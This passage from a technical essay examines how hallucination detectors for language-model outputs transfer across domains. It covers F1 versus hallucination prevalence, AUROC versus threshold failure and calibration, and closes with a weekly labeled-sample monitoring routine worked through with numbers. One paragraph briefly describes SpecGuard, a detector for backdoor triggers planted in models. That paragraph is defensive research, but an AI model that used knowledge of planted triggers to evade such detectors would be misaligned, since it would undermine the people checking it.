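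| Threshold from | Tested on commonsense (2.5% hallucinated) | Tested on open-domain questions (74%) | Tested on science (93%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Open-domain questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Flagging everything | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

When thresholds were transferred between the two domains with high hallucination rates, the F1 scores were 0.82 and 0.85. Flagging every output would have scored higher in both, so these scores are not evidence that the thresholds transfer well. On commonsense questions, F1 fell to 0.06, but only five of the 200 outputs were hallucinations, and flagging everything gives just 0.05. The fall therefore doesn't show that the detectors rank answers worse there. Even a threshold that caught all five hallucinations would have an F1 of 0.06 if it flagged about 160 outputs.

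The prevalence correction shows why such a threshold fails. At a prevalence of 93%, flagging everything has an F1 of 0.96, so the best threshold for F1 on a calibrated probability is at least 0.48. If the scores within each class stayed the same, an output with a probability of 0.48 in the science domain would have a probability of about 0.002 at a prevalence of 2.5%, which is too low for almost anyone to want to flag it.

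Cherif also attributes the pattern mainly to hallucination rates and recommends a separate threshold for each domain. That is sensible, but the experiment can't show how much the scores changed. Balanced accuracy would have been more informative, because flagging every output scores 0.5 on it regardless of the hallucination rate. The F1 of 0.19 within the commonsense domain is also weak evidence because it depends on five hallucinated outputs.

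The science threshold has an F1 of only 0.85 in its own domain, which is lower than flagging every output would score. A search over all thresholds would have done at least as well as flagging everything on the data used to choose the threshold. Cherif may have tested the threshold on separate outputs, or the search may have left out the lowest thresholds. Leaving them out would also help explain why two domains gave identical results.

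### Detectors that follow their training data

A detector can inherit a hallucination rate from its training data even if its user never chooses a threshold. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) tested seven detection methods on 6,461 outputs from six tasks, including summarization, translation and writing biographies. People had marked the hallucinated words in each output.

The PsiloQA detector was trained on synthetic answers, 96% of which contained hallucinations, and it tended to flag too much on question-answering data where hallucinations were rare. A detector trained on RAGTruth, whose training summaries mostly contain few hallucinated words, flagged too little on other summaries.

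On a set of older news summaries, 91% of which contain a hallucination, the PsiloQA detector has a sentence-level F1 score of 0.906 and the RAGTruth-trained detector 0.566. On RAGTruth's own question-answering data, the PsiloQA detector scores 0.094 and the RAGTruth-trained detector 0.869.

Some of these figures are probably close to what a detector would score by flagging everything or nothing. Huang and Lane average F1 over outputs, and an output without hallucinations apparently counts as 1 if nothing in it is flagged and 0 otherwise. The older summaries average about 20 words, so most are probably one sentence long. Flagging every sentence would then score about 0.91, the same as the PsiloQA figure. About 18% of RAGTruth's question-answering outputs contain a hallucination, so flagging nothing there would score about 0.82, not far below 0.869.

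The same arithmetic gives a rough false-alarm rate. If this reading of the F1 calculation is right, PsiloQA must have flagged something in at least 88% of the correct RAGTruth answers, because leaving more than about 11% of them unflagged would have raised its average F1 above 0.094.

This evidence doesn't establish that the training rate alone caused the errors, because Huang and Lane didn't retrain the same detector with different shares of hallucinated outputs. The training sets also differ in their texts and labels, and the test sets follow different annotation rules. Belikova and Rykov describe a broader trade-off in which more training on labeled examples often improves accuracy on familiar data but makes a detector transfer less well to other models, domains and definitions of hallucination.

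Huang and Lane recommend training data that reflects the expected hallucination rate or explicitly accounts for it. If a detector gives scores, adjusting its threshold takes less work than retraining and may remove some of the excess flags. *SHAM-Bench* doesn't test this, because it compares final flags and some of its detectors return only passages of text. A prompted GPT-5-mini had the most consistent results across tasks, but it didn't return a score either, so users couldn't adjust a threshold.

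### Why a stable AUROC can hide a failed threshold

AUROC depends only on the order of the new scores, so it stays the same if they all rise by the same amount, but the old threshold may then flag far more outputs.

*SpecGuard* (2026) addresses a related problem, detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone has planted in a model. The average score for harmless inputs ranged from about 0.68 on news summarization to 0.83 on math problems. Inputs with a trigger still scored far lower on average, but a cut-off suited to one task could be badly wrong for another.

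Transfer tests of hallucination detectors usually report AUROC. *TriLens* (2026) reports an average of 0.848 over 12 pairs of different training and test datasets, and *ICR Probe* (2025) reports at least 0.66 on unseen datasets. These figures show that the scores still rank hallucinations above correct answers to some extent on new data, but they don't show how many correct answers a threshold chosen on the original data would flag.

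Sometimes a detector ranks outputs poorly on new data, so a new threshold would help little. In *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026), AUROC fell to between 0.334 and 0.585 when detectors checked reasoning steps from models other than the one used in training. By contrast, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that its probes work well on the outputs of other models.

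Calibration errors and false-alarm rates measured after such a change are much harder to find. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) more generally criticizes research outside the calibration field for often introducing models and benchmarks without measuring calibration. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) is promising because it trains correctness predictors with calibration errors below 0.03 and tests transfer to unseen models and a second dataset.

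Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, report balanced accuracy alongside AUROC, which helps separate bad rankings from bad thresholds. They trained small probes on the activations of Gemma 3 4B and moved them between three question-answering datasets. The last column below estimates the best balanced accuracy possible at each AUROC, assuming that the scores in the two classes follow bell curves of equal width:

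| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Estimated best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | BioASQ | 0.868 | 0.781 | 0.79 |
| TriviaQA | NQ-Open | 0.721 | 0.653 | 0.66 |
| NQ-Open | TriviaQA | 0.684 | 0.622 | 0.63 |
| NQ-Open | BioASQ | 0.809 | 0.540 | 0.73 |
| BioASQ | TriviaQA | 0.626 | 0.502 | 0.59 |
| BioASQ | NQ-Open | 0.646 | 0.500 | 0.60 |

The estimate is Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC)/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first three transfers come close to it, so their thresholds still work. The other three are at or near 0.5, although their rankings are better than chance. The NQ-Open probe's threshold is almost useless on BioASQ, even though the probe separates the classes better there than on its own dataset, where its AUROC was 0.702.

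A change in prevalence alone would leave both measures unchanged, so the scores themselves must have changed. The exact numbers are less certain, because the NQ-Open probe's own AUROC was 0.628 in one run and 0.702 in another. The study also excluded questions that the model answered correctly in only some attempts, so real outputs would probably be harder to classify.

A low F1 doesn't necessarily mean the threshold has failed. Rathmayr and colleagues train a probe on the internal states of a separate language model as it reads finished answers. A threshold of 0.5 gives nearly the best possible F1 over all 2,700 RAGTruth test responses, 35% of which are hallucinated. On the responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, where only about 10% are hallucinated, their largest probe has AUROCs of 0.811 and 0.824 but an F1 of about 0.40.

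If we again assume the scores follow bell curves, the best possible F1 at these AUROCs and prevalences would be about 0.39 for GPT-4 and 0.43 for GPT-3.5-turbo. A new threshold might therefore raise F1 very little. The paper is still right that users with a different hallucination rate should set their own threshold, especially if they care about something other than F1.

The probabilities need correcting in any case, because the probe's training, like HaloScope's, gave the two classes equal total weight. Even if the probe's scores were otherwise accurate, a score of 0.5 would mean a 35% chance of hallucination in the full test set and about a 10% chance for either of those two models.

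Rathmayr and colleagues also applied their probes to HaluEval, where AUROC ranged from 0.643 to 0.943 depending on the task and the model that processed the answers. They warn that the default threshold is even less reliable there, but give no threshold-based results.

### A monitoring routine

Scores can reveal some changes within hours, but only labels show whether the flags are still right. A practical routine combines the two:

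1. Every day, record the flag rate, the share of missing scores, and the median, 90th and 99th percentiles of the scores.
2. Every week, label a random sample of flagged outputs and another of unflagged outputs, without showing the reviewers the scores or flags.
3. Weight each label by the number of outputs it represents, and estimate recall and the false-alarm rate.
4. If the interval for a rate excludes its target, look for the cause and refit the threshold or calibration.

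The daily figures serve only as a warning. Suppose a detector has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 10% of outputs are hallucinated. It flags 12.5% of all outputs. If prevalence falls to 5% and the false-alarm rate rises to 8.9%, it still flags 12.5%, but the share of flags that are right falls from 64% to 32%. The score quantiles might reveal the change, since most outputs are correct and their scores have moved.

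*HalluScan* suggests monitoring a composite quality score called HalluScore. Its correlation with an automatic measure of answer quality was 0.103, so it accounts for about 1% of the variation in that measure. A stable HalluScore would therefore be poor evidence that nothing had changed.

Now suppose the company using this detector produces 10,000 outputs a week and wants a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. It normally gets about 1,250 flags, give or take 65. One week it gets 1,700, and reviewers label 600 outputs:

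| Group | Outputs | Labeled | Found hallucinated | Weight per label | Estimated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,700 | 200 | 110 | 8.5 | 935 |
| Unflagged | 8,300 | 400 | 12 | 20.75 | 249 |

The estimated prevalence is (935 + 249)/10,000, or 11.8%, and recall is 935/1,184, or 79%. Without the weights, recall would seem to be 110/122, or 90%, because the company labeled a much larger share of the flagged outputs than of the unflagged ones.

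An estimated 765 of the 1,700 flags are false alarms. There are about 8,816 correct outputs, so the false-alarm rate is 8.7%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7.4% to 9.9%. The whole interval is above the 5% target. The interval for recall is much wider, from about 70% to 88%, mainly because reviewers found only 12 misses.

The labels also help identify the cause. If only prevalence had changed, a flag rate of 17% would imply a prevalence of (0.17 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 16%, but the estimate from the labels is between about 10% and 14%. Correct outputs are getting higher scores than before, so the company should check for a new prompt, longer answers or a software update.

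The company can refit the threshold by raising it until only the 51 highest-scoring of the 90 labeled false alarms remain above it. Each labeled false alarm represents 8.5 outputs, so the estimated false-alarm rate would be 51 × 8.5/8,816, or 4.9%. If 98 of the 110 labeled hits also remain above the new threshold, recall falls to about 70%. The company should test the new threshold on the next week's labels, since it used this week's to choose the threshold. A conformal guarantee would require a fresh random sample of correct outputs.

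Repeated checks will also raise false alerts. With a 95% interval each week, a rate that stays on target will still trigger two or three refits a year. The company could wait for a second bad week before making a small adjustment, but should act immediately on a large jump. Combining four weeks of labels would roughly halve the width of the intervals if nothing changed over those weeks.

Labeling more outputs just below the threshold can make finding misses more efficient, provided each score range gets its own weight. Some of the lowest-scoring outputs should still be labeled, because answers that confidently repeat outdated prices would be among them.
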